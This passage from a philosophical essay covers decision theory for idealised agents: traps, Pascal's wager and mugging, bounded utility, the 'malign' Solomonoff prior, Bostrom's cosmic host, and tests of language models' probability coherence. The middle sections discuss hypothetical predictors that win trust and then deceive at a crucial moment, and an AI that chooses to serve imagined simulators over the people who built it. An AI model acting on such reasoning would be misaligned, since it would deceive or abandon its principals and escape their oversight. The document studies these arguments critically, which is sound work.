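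But if the threat is real, the agent pulls the lever once and gets nothing forever. The guarantee still holds, because it compares the agent's prospects with the best available from wherever the agent has ended up. In hell every action is equally bad, so every action is optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with this guarantee "has to explore all the traps because they might contain hidden treasure". They also give a limit on the total reward the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start, but it applies only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes, which excludes hell.

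Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the danger is general. If an agent is guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment, and the true environment offers no way to heaven, then with probability 1 the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

The proof uses hypothetical environments that contain a heaven. Suppose the agent has tried something dangerous three times and gained nothing. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far and sends it to heaven on the fourth try. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to try again. If the fourth try fails, the same argument applies to a fifth. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested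 it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out forever.

AIXI itself can decide to stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given this result. In their example, a safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent has a credence of 1/2 that the second action will never pay and 1/4 that it pays from the start. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the second action at once is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe one, so the agent should explore early. If the second action still pays nothing at step 100, the agent's credence that it never will rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent takes the safe action from then on.

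Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its exploratory actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. Leaving exploration to the mentor avoids reckless experiments, but a mentor who always rings the bell would never show Mentee what the lever does.

### Pascal's wager

The dogmatic prior works by making hell very probable. In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a small probability is enough if the stakes are infinite. His argument is about whether to "wager for God", meaning to believe in God or at least take steps towards belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives these payoffs, where a, b and c are finite.

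| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

If the agent's credence in God is p, then

expected utility of wagering for God = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a = ∞

expected utility of wagering against God = p × b + (1 − p) × c, which is finite

Pascal concludes that anyone with a positive credence in God should wager for him, whether that credence is 0.5 or one in a trillion. The argument doesn't apply to an agent with a credence of 0, or to one with no credence about God at all. An agent that accepts regularity can't have a credence of 0 if God's existence is an open possibility.

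One objection is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue in the same way. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent rivals by imagining, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* adds that the infinite reward could come from something other than a god, such as a pleasure machine that rewards people whatever they believe. If an agent gives two rivals positive credence, siding with either has infinite expected utility.

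George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing the most probable god. He and William Lycan argued that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest and so the most probable. Their argument depends on the same disputed judgments about simplicity as Swinburne's. The tie-breaker also assumes that all the expected utilities are positively infinite. If one possible god infinitely rewards people who wager for Pascal's God and another infinitely punishes them, the expected utility of that wager is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

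Antony Duff and Alan Hájek raised a different objection, which applies even if there is only one possible god. Suppose someone wagers for God only if a coin lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins. Someone who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger also has some chance of ending up a believer, so that plan has infinite expected utility too. If every action has infinite expected utility, Pascal's argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

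Bradley Monton replies that if the coin lands tails, the person is back where they started and has the same reason to toss it again, so they will almost certainly wager for God eventually. But this reply does not work for every random method. Someone could roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, wagering for God only if they roll a 1. The chance of ever rolling a 1 is only 1/2.

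Other defenders attribute the problem to the arithmetic of infinity. A 90% chance of heaven seems clearly better than a 10% chance, even though both have infinite expected utility. Hájek has offered versions of the wager that represent the value of salvation differently, so that a lower chance of it is worth less. Without some such change, the problem is hard to escape, because even someone who gives a one-in-a-million credence to all of Pascal's assumptions gets an infinite expected utility for every action.

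### What heaven is worth to AIXI

AIXI avoids these infinities because its rewards are bounded and discounted. If the first reward counts for 1/2 and each later one for half as much as the one before, an eternity of maximal reward is worth 1 in total. A one-in-a-million credence that some sacrifice leads to heaven then adds at most a millionth to the value of making it. Tossing a coin to decide whether to make the sacrifice adds half as much, so mixed strategies no longer tie with the wager. A heaven that starts after 20 steps is worth about a millionth even if it is certain. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about its next reward as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Discounting more slowly than in this example would make distant heavens matter more, but the total would still be finite.

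AIXI already uses bounded, discounted rewards, and these limits do not protect it from the dogmatic prior. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that without some limit, an agent with a prior like Solomonoff's may have no usable expected utilities, so there is a reason to impose limits besides avoiding Pascal's problem.

In a simple version of the difficulty, an agent assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to hypotheses under which it would receive utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If every second utility is negative, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge.

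An agent's designer might hope to avoid this with a utility function that grows more slowly. De Blanc shows that with a complexity prior, slow growth is not enough if the agent's utility is computable, depends on its percepts and has no upper limit:

- Take the first n programs on a list of all programs, and find the largest number that any of them prints before stopping. As n increases, this number exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
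- Each such program can serve as part of an environment that works out a sequence of percepts with at least that much utility and then produces it.
- The probabilities of these environments can shrink only so fast, because a computable function sets a floor under them. Infinitely many of the environments therefore offer more utility than one divided by their probability, and each of these adds at least 1 to the expected utility.

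If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because some environments match everything the agent has seen and deliver enormous utility later, and neither does choosing a different reference machine. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that, in a similar setting, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

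De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this result. The agent could have a utility function that no computer can calculate, or it could ignore some computable environments. Its utility could also depend on the world instead of on its percepts. De Blanc compares caring only about percepts to caring about how one perceives one's family but not about the family itself. The theorem would not cover an agent that cared about the world, but a similar argument might. He suggests that the simplest solution is to make utility bounded.

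### Pascal's mugging

Finite stakes also cause trouble when they are enormous. Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he does not get it. Even the much smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high. Solomonoff's prior assigns lower probability to hypotheses that take more bits to describe. A short program can specify 3^^^^3, so the size of the threat adds few bits. The magic powers add many more, but they don't lower the probability nearly enough to offset the number of victims.

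The threat gives the agent no reason to pay if the stranger is just as likely to kill the people when he gets the money as when he doesn't. Yudkowsky argues that these two probabilities would have to match almost perfectly, because any difference much larger than 1 in 3^^^^3 would outweigh everything else the agent cares about. A commenter adds that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which is some reason to expect a difference.

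Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. He first promises to bring back much more money the next day. Pascal sensibly answers that the larger the promised sum, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal's credence that he has the powers and will keep his promise is one in 10 quadrillion, and the contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so

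expected gain = 10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

Someone might accept that Pascal did the right thing. This is easier to accept when the story involves no magic, as in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals only to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. But anyone who always accepts such offers is easy to exploit, since the stranger can simply promise more. De Blanc's result creates a worse problem for an agent with a complexity prior and unbounded utility. The calculation above considers only one hypothesis. When the agent considers all of them, the expected utilities of paying and refusing may both be undefined, in which case it cannot conclude that paying is better.

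Another response is to give extreme claims lower priors. Robin Hanson proposed that a hypothesis should have a lower prior the more people it would let one person affect, an adjustment that became known as a leverage penalty. If the penalty is proportional to the number of people, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky objected, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, that this could penalise hypotheses probable enough to take seriously. *Pascal's Muggle* illustrates the problem with a stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. Someone whose prior for this is below one in a googolplex would have to keep disbelieving him even after he snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared. Overcoming that prior would take more than 10^100 bits of evidence, which nobody could collect in a lifetime.

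Yudkowsky also considers penalising hypotheses for the computing time and memory they require, since simulating so many people would take a lot of both. But the same penalty would make it more probable that distant galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computing than real ones.

An agent could instead keep its credences but ignore those below some very small threshold when it makes decisions. If the mugger then did something miraculous, the agent's credence in his claim could rise above the threshold, and it would start to take him seriously. But many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose an agent ignores every probability below one in a million, and skipping a safety check has a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster. If the agent considers each check separately, it will skip them all. After two million skipped checks, the chance of at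 least one disaster is about 63%.

Bounded utility blocks the mugging without changing any credences. Suppose the utility of n happy days is n / (n + 1,000,000), which is always less than 1. For someone with 10,000 days left, giving up one day lowers utility by about a millionth of a unit. The mugger has a 10^−16 probability of keeping his promise, so the promise can't add more than 10^−16 to expected utility, and the person should keep the wallet. Bounds play a similar role for populations of programs in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). Even if almost all the programs end up equally fit, a small chance of one catastrophic program can drive expected utility towards minus infinity. This can't happen if the average utility at each level of fitness is a continuous and bounded function of fitness.

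AIXI's designers bound its utility by limiting its rewards, but the agent does not have to maximise rewards. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI so that a designer can choose a utility function over whole histories. They do this partly because an agent maximising a reward signal might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they give it. They require the utility function to be continuous, so histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. If there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is also bounded.

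A bound has the drawback of making an agent care less about differences near the top of the scale. With the formula above, a billion happy days are worth about 0.9990 and a trillion about 0.999999, so the agent would choose a billion days for certain over a 99.8% chance of a trillion. With a higher bound, this effect would start at larger rewards, but the agent would be open to larger promises and threats. Likewise, an agent that already expects an outcome near the bottom of the scale has little reason to avoid further harm.

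## Creators who control what the agent sees

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a predictor using Solomonoff's prior might give a large share of its credence to beings in another universe who control what it observes. Pascal's mugger has to tell Pascal about his powers, but the predictor would consider these beings without being told about them. They would simulate its surroundings and show it accurate observations until it had to predict something important, then change what they showed it. People who accept the argument call the prior "malign".

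In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) gives Conway's Game of Life as an example of a simple universe. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one short rule. Xu guesses that 16 bytes (128 bits) could encode the rule, a starting pattern from which intelligent life develops, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. His more cautious range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. Nobody has found such a pattern, but Xu expects many simple universes to contain evolution, and evolution to produce beings with goals.

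If these beings work out their own physics, they will see that it is simple, and they can infer that a short program runs their universe and prints part of it. Every Solomonoff predictor gives this program some weight, so whoever controls the printed part controls what that program predicts. In Xu's human version, a program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could make it print anything they liked by moving iron. That program is too long to get much weight, so the beings would look for a simpler channel, such as a cell near the ones that were on at the start.

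The beings would want to influence predictors because some predictors guide important decisions. If someone uses a predictor to decide which program to run next, the beings could mislead it so that the person runs a program that recreates them in that person's universe. But a hypothesis loses weight when it predicts badly, so the beings would simulate the predictor's world, copy its observations into their channel for as long as necessary, and insert false data only when doing so could change an important decision.

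Xu argues that a program can predict well and then stop doing so without anyone writing the switch into its code. The code contains only the beings' physics and starting pattern, and the beings decide on the deception themselves. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program should be longer than one that keeps predicting well, as Bensinger said of programs that switch to "DEATH".

### Two ways to describe a camera

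Suppose the predictor's observations come from a camera on Earth. One program simulates our universe and finds the camera in it. Another simulates the beings' universe and reads their channel. The beings have to pick our universe out of all those they could simulate, so both routes pay for our laws of physics. The beings may save bits on the camera's location. The first program has to distinguish the camera from everywhere else, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust. The beings care only about places where someone is using a predictor to make an important decision, so they choose from a much shorter list. With invented figures:

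| | Physics alone | Through the simulators |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators' universe and a channel they control | none | 130 bits |
| Deciding to do this, if 1 civilisation in 1,000 does | none | 10 bits |
| Our universe's laws and starting state | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| The camera's location | 300 bits | 100 bits |
| Total | 1,300 bits | 1,240 bits |

The simulators are then 2^60, or about 10^18, times as probable as physics alone. But if the shorter list saved only 100 bits instead of 200, their total would be 1,340 bits, and physics alone would be about 10^12 times as probable as the simulators. The result depends on whether the shorter list saves more bits on location than specifying the simulators adds.

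Xu estimates part of the saving. The simulators can ignore predictors whose reference machine gives their universe little weight, which he guesses leaves between one in a million and one in a billion of them. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which leaves perhaps one in 1,000 of decisions. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, well short of the 128 needed to specify their universe. Ignoring all the places where nobody is predicting anything could save more, but Xu gives no figure for that.

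He also estimates that it takes at least a megabyte of information to specify a situation in which someone makes an important decision with a particular version of the prior. The odds depend on the difference between the two totals, so a difference of 128 bits means odds of more than 10^38 to 1 however large the totals are. The 10 to 1,000 bytes needed to describe a universe can therefore matter, even though they are few compared with a megabyte.

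Charlie Steiner at first suspected that the argument fails because the complicated worlds that someone might want to influence far outnumber the simple worlds that could influence them. After comparing rough estimates of the program lengths, he became about 85% confident that the argument works. He allows that some clever way of writing the laws of physics around the observer might reverse this result, presumably because such laws would not need a separate address for the camera. He still doesn't find the conclusion alarming, and titled his post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It’s not a big deal* (2022). Xu also concedes that the problem may not matter in the real world, since the prior is so hard to compute.

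### What the simulators would have to know

No experiment could show the simulators which part of their universe the program prints, because printing has no effect inside that universe. Defenders answer that the simulators can send their message through many channels at once, and that they do well enough if a small fraction of the programs containing them read one of those channels. Similarly, only a small fraction of the programs that simulate our universe read the agent's camera.

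The creators may also be unable to control the simplest channels. A program that reads a cell from the first moment of their universe prints a great deal before anyone is alive to interfere. Christiano replies that a program that models physics alone has the same problem, because the camera did not exist at the start of our universe. Both programs need an instruction to start late, and that instruction can be short because a short expression can specify a very large number.

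A deeper problem is that nothing in the simulators' universe can compute the predictor, because it weighs every program, including theirs, and no program can do that. They could study an approximation instead, but a good one would have to simulate their own universe, including the approximation itself, and so on. Each nested simulation would run more slowly than the one containing it, so the simulators would never catch up with the events they hoped to influence.

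The usual answer is that the simulators need only a rough understanding of the agent. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building a copy of it. This seems right about gaining weight, since the simulators need only know that the agent rewards accurate predictions. It is less convincing about the deception itself, because they must also know which false prediction would lead to the decision they want, and when to make it.

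Simulators in different universes presumably want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even 100 equally simple civilisations could avoid cancelling each other out if each acted on only 1% of occasions. He also considers whether people everywhere might see the danger and stop using the prior for decisions, so that nobody would gain by influencing it. Simulators could still gain if some people started using the prior before they noticed the danger.

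### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Cole Wyeth used to think that the argument didn't reveal a flaw in the prior even if it worked, because an agent that expects interference is reasoning correctly if the evidence suggests that we live in a simulation whose owners will interfere. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he says that conversations with other researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, persuaded him that the prior is flawed. Solomonoff's predictor, like AIXI, does not expect to be running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Its prior therefore makes it surprising that its data come from a robot's camera and not from a dust cloud. Simulators interested in decision makers would explain this.

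People already know that anything reasoning about the universe is part of it, so they have less to explain. If a predictor assumed it was a machine somewhere making an important prediction, the camera's location in the table would take 100 bits to specify by either route. Physics alone would then take 1,100 bits and the simulators would still take 1,240, making physics alone 140 bits shorter.

Wyeth compares the malign-prior argument to one that might persuade a Cartesian dualist to believe in God, which Wyeth shortens to "I think, therefore God exists." The dualist's argument is that it seems unlikely you would be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in you, and you should find out what that being wants.

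Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar diagnosis in a review below Xu's post, and thinks the danger extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any Cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations and is clever enough to work out what simulators elsewhere would want. In Kosoy's story, seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being wants to help whoever summoned it. But it wonders why it is the "Holy One" and not a milkmaid, concludes that simulators are the best explanation, and decides to serve them instead of the wizards.

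One commenter objects that no abstract argument about simulators could motivate them to stab their family. Kosoy answers that people do counterintuitive things because they believe gods will send them to heaven or hell. The commenter replies that they can't imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument, and that religious people who act this way usually have more direct motives. A human can doubt a whole style of reasoning like this, but a Solomonoff predictor has no doubt beyond the weights it gives its programs. Kosoy thinks a robust defence probably has to remove the Cartesian assumption.

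Wyeth still doubts that the argument succeeds. The simulators' universe would have to be simple yet produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because a very late moment in its history may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about universes they can't reach, have enormous computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with similar civilisations elsewhere.

The agent can also learn from the absence of interference, since each important moment that passes normally is evidence against simulators who would have acted then. Dai had argued that this would not reduce their total weight, because they could abandon each simulation after tampering with it and start again from an untouched copy of history. Wyeth answers that the moments worth tampering with need short descriptions, which are limited in number, so such moments must become rare. The agent should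 eventually stop expecting interference, although this could take many years. Overall, he guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent could protect itself by refusing to do what the simulators want, since they would then have no reason to simulate it. Another replies that the agent has to form beliefs about its situation before it can apply that policy, and that a malign hypothesis looks to the agent like an ordinary belief about the world.

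### Penalising long computations

The speed prior that Xu describes adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that takes 2^400 steps is treated as 400 bits longer. This lowers the prior weight of programs that rely on simulators, who have to evolve, learn their own physics and simulate other universes before they predict anything useful.

But the physics-only program is slow too, because it computes billions of years of galaxies to reach one camera. Suppose it takes 2^400 steps and the simulators' program takes 2^430. The speed prior then cuts the simulators' 60-bit lead in the table to 30 bits. They would fall behind only if their program took more than 2^60 times as long as the physics-only program. A logarithmic penalty therefore weakens the argument but doesn't necessarily defeat it.

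A fixed time limit would be harsher. One commenter on Wyeth's post favours a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and notes that its total log loss would still be bounded. Another points out that such a predictor would probably have to exclude our universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it takes so much computing. The predictor would have to rely on faster programs that predict well, and some of those might contain agents with goals. Xu reports a related point from Evan Hubinger that a fast way to do a task may be to search for a program that does it, and a fast search may select a slow program.

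The limit on total loss doesn't rule out a rare deception. Suppose the limit is 1,000 bits. A program with its own goals could predict perfectly for years, gain almost all the weight, and then at one crucial moment lead the predictor to give the true outcome a probability of only 1/1,000. This would add only about 10 bits to the predictor's total loss.

Xu also considers choosing the reference machine at random, by making it depend on precise details of history that the simulators would need a lot of computing power to reproduce. If they can't tell which machine a predictor uses, they lose the 20 to 30 bits they gained by concentrating on machines that favour them. This would not help against simulators with enough computing power to reproduce the history easily.

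### How far a simulator resembles God

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument for malignity depends little on Solomonoff's prior and that a more general argument could replace the part that uses it. An agent that thinks, for any reason, that it is probably in a simulation should consider what the simulators want. In that sense, the simulators are candidates for the role that God plays in religious life.

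If the agent is in a simulation, its simulators control everything it observes. They could suspend the laws of physics, answer a prayer or end the world. They could also give people an afterlife by continuing their lives after they die in the simulation, a possibility Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. But the simulators in Christiano's argument evolved in a universe whose laws they did not choose. They might never have existed, there are things they can't compute, and they need not be good. They are closer to the demon Descartes imagined, which deceived him about everything he perceived, than to the God of classical theism.

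Simulators who intend to interfere also differ from idle souls, because they affect what the agent should expect to see. Suppose these simulators have 90% of the weight and one in ten of them, by weight, is about to alter the next observation. Even a pure predictor then gives an altered observation a probability of at least 0.09, whether or not it has a view about who would be responsible.

If the agent is not in a simulation, the simulators can affect it only through the weight its prior gives them, so they could not affect an agent that gave them none. The God of theism, by contrast, would have power over an agent whatever its credences were.

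### Bostrom's cosmic host

Christiano treats unseen simulators as attackers. Bostrom suggests that we, and any superintelligent AI we build, may have reason to cooperate with them. He calls them part of a "cosmic host", meaning the being or beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale of reality. The host could be advanced civilisations, superintelligent machines, simulators, one or more gods, or a mixture.

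Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because there are several ways for one to exist. We may be living in a simulation. The universe may be infinite, or one of many, in which case advanced civilisations would exist somewhere. Some religion may be true. Humans may also build a superintelligence that later becomes a host.

He argues that the host may care about places it does not control. A simulator might need to leave its simulation alone for it to serve its purpose, and God might hold back to leave room for free will. Members of the host could also reach understandings without meeting, by predicting one another's choices and adjusting their own. So there may be cosmic norms, much as there are norms within a club or between countries.

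Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons to follow the host's norms. Our interests may depend on how the host responds to us. We may also have a moral reason to respect its preferences, just as a passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to insist on closing it. And if there are objective moral truths, beings who know far more than we do about everything else probably know more about those too.

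On this view, an AI should be what Bostrom calls a good cosmic citizen. It would respect the host's norms, contribute to the wider community and not insist on getting its own way. An AI fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. Bostrom says the host may want humans to build superintelligence, because it could understand and follow the host's norms better than people can. The host may therefore dislike delays that make it more likely that nobody ever builds one. But it may also prefer that humans first learn to control what the AI wants, as long as the result is friendly enough to the host.

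A critical essay, *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), describes Bostrom's case as resting on five assumptions, each depending on the earlier ones. Rationality has to be a useful guide to how advanced civilisations think. Some of these civilisations have to be able to coordinate and to have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences have to be morally binding on us or prudent for us to follow, and a superintelligence has to be able to discover them. If each assumption had a probability of 0.7 given the earlier ones, the probability of all five would be about 0.17.

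The essay gives reasons to doubt several of them. Treaties between distant stars could take thousands of years to negotiate or enforce. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, take no interest in anyone else, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. The essay also distinguishes norms, which last because many parties expect one another to comply, from domination, in which a stronger party can impose rules with almost no effort. The demands of a simulator that can switch off our world would usually be domination, and would give us a prudential reason to obey but much less of a moral one.

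The essay describes humility towards the host as sensible but hard to practise, because nobody can follow norms without knowing them. An AI that tried to infer the norms would also face Kosoy's problem. Its guesses about the host would depend on its prior, and a prior that wrongly favoured certain simulators would lead it to defer to them.

Lincoln Cannon's *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) welcomes Bostrom's paper from a religious perspective. Cannon is a theist and a transhumanist (someone who hopes technology will greatly extend human abilities), and he regards the host as functioning as God. He says it is "logically and probabilistically" incoherent to trust that humanity will become superhuman while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists.

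The probability axioms alone allow an agent to have a credence of 0.8 that humanity will become superhuman and 0.1 that any superhuman intelligence exists now. These credences are incoherent only if the agent also accepts a premise connecting them. For example, if its credence that another superhuman intelligence already exists, given that humanity will become superhuman, is 0.9, then its credence that superhuman intelligence already exists must be at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Bostrom's arguments about simulations and large universes are reasons to accept such a premise, but an agent that rejects them can keep both original credences.

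## Whether the results apply to AI systems being built

Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI, because neither is computable. Companies instead build language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human writing, and agents that use these models to plan and act. Some of the earlier results don't carry over to these systems. AIXI can't represent itself as a machine, but a language model's training data include descriptions of the hardware it runs on. The dogmatic prior controls AIXI through its calculation of expected reward, which a language model doesn't use to choose its words. How much else carries over depends on how closely these models resemble the ideal predictor and whether the probabilities they state work like credences.

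### Training as a search for short programs

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that running it approximates his predictions. Their argument relies on data compression. If a model gives each of the four tokens in a phrase a probability of 1/2, a computer can store the phrase in about 4 bits and recover it by running the model. If training raises each probability to 0.9, about 0.6 bits are enough. The model and the compressed text together form a program that prints the text, so better predictions mean a shorter program.

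Wan and Mei add up the weights of all such programs for a given text. This total grows as the model's predictions improve, but it can't exceed Solomonoff's prior, which also includes the weights of all other programs.

Wan and Mei's result is weaker than it sounds. The model's parameters would take billions of bits to write down, but Wan and Mei build them into the reference machine, so they add nothing to the length of a program. Someone could give a god hypothesis a short program in the same way, and by Sterkenburg's argument every computable predictor counts as an approximation on some machine. Wan and Mei's total can also grow towards its upper bound and still stay far below it. By their own estimate, their encoding uses about 2 extra bits per token, so for a passage of 1,000 tokens the total is more than 2^2,000 times smaller than the probability the model itself gives the passage. Rescaling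 the next-token probabilities cancels this factor but leaves only the model's own prediction, which they don't prove is close to Solomonoff's.

They also used the theory to choose the worked examples in a prompt, picking the ones the model was least confident about. This made models better at classifying spam messages, emotions and news stories. But other theories of learning also imply that practising on hard cases helps.

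In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on sequences generated by random programs on a universal machine. In theory, a flexible enough network trained perfectly on unlimited data of this kind would predict as Solomonoff's method does. Larger networks predicted better in their experiments, and some of what the networks learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

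Commercial models learn mostly from human writing, so their predictions about the word "God" depend on what people write about God, not on the length of any program. A good model will predict different continuations after "As a Catholic, I believe" and "As an atheist, I believe", but neither prediction is a credence about God, however accurate it may be.

Solomonoff's preference for simplicity is easy to misapply to language models. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, for example, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write six possible rules for each of a set of small grid puzzles. They multiplied each rule's accuracy by its simplicity, which they measured by length in tokens, from 1 for the shortest rule to 0 for the longest. Suppose we scored three explanations of lightning this way: "Thor did it" at 5 tokens, a remark about static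 electricity at 25, and Maxwell's equations at 45. Their simplicity scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0, so the equations would score 0 overall however well they fitted the data. Yudkowsky warned against this mistake of measuring the length of an explanation in English instead of the length of a program.

### Whether stated probabilities add up

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, a chatbot can state a probability for the sentence "God exists". That number might be only generated text and not a credence. If it is a credence, it should be consistent with the other probabilities the chatbot states.

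*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether the probabilities that models give to a claim and its negation sum to 1. The researchers used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked of each label whether it was correct and whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Jev's probabilities for the three labels also added up to 1.14 on average, rather than 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, the average difference was 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities. When the researchers instead took them from how strongly it favoured "yes" or "no" as its next word, the difference was 0.293, and the model rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 pairs. What looks like a model's credence therefore depends partly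 on how it is measured.

Models' answers also tend to be more coherent when related questions are asked in the same chat. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to 30 groups of related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers to more than half of the groups broke the rule being tested, for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions in one chat, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4. The models can apply the rules to numbers within a chat, but their answers in different chats often don't come from a single coherent set of credences.

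Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set seven newer models a harder test. In one item, a model reads conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with each source's track record. It then answers separate questions about whether the plant will close, whether one newspaper is careful, and whether the plant will close if the newspaper is or isn't careful. The correct answers fit together:

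P(closes) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

where 0.258 is the probability that the newspaper is careful. Potash measured the gap between each model's direct answer and the figure its other answers implied. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from inconsistency that persists however one asks.

| Model | Average gap | Variation from rewording | Persistent inconsistency |
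|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The figures are in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The last two columns cover only the reworded questions and use a different kind of average, so they can exceed the first. The best two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's, because Gemini's errors persist when the wording changes.

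In Potash's test, models had little trouble with simple sums, or with short problems about a single claim, like the one about the textile plant, when every number was stated. No model's average gap on these short problems was above 0.055. Chains of linked claims were harder for most models even with every number stated, and Haiku's average gap was 0.38. The largest gaps, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, came from chains that described the evidence only in words. Arguments about God usually take this form. Within every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers, so a large gap in a model's answers about God would be a warning sign even though nobody can check those answers. A small gap would be weaker evidence of accuracy, since coherent answers can still be wrong.

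Models can also fail a cruder test by contradicting themselves when asked the same question again. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely do this, but models fine-tuned on a narrow task often do, including on questions about introspection and AI safety.

None of these studies focuses on claims about God, souls or life after death. Researchers could easily test a model's credences in such claims by asking it for the probability that God exists, that God doesn't exist, that at least one god exists, and that God exists and answers prayers, with each question asked in a separate chat and in several wordings.

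### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) studied models with up to about 15 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. They measured, for example, how much "I prefer reading social observers" raised the probability of "My favourite author is Jane Austen" relative to the same sentence about Shakespeare. They compared this with the change Bayes' rule required, given the model's other probabilities. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was generally higher in larger models.

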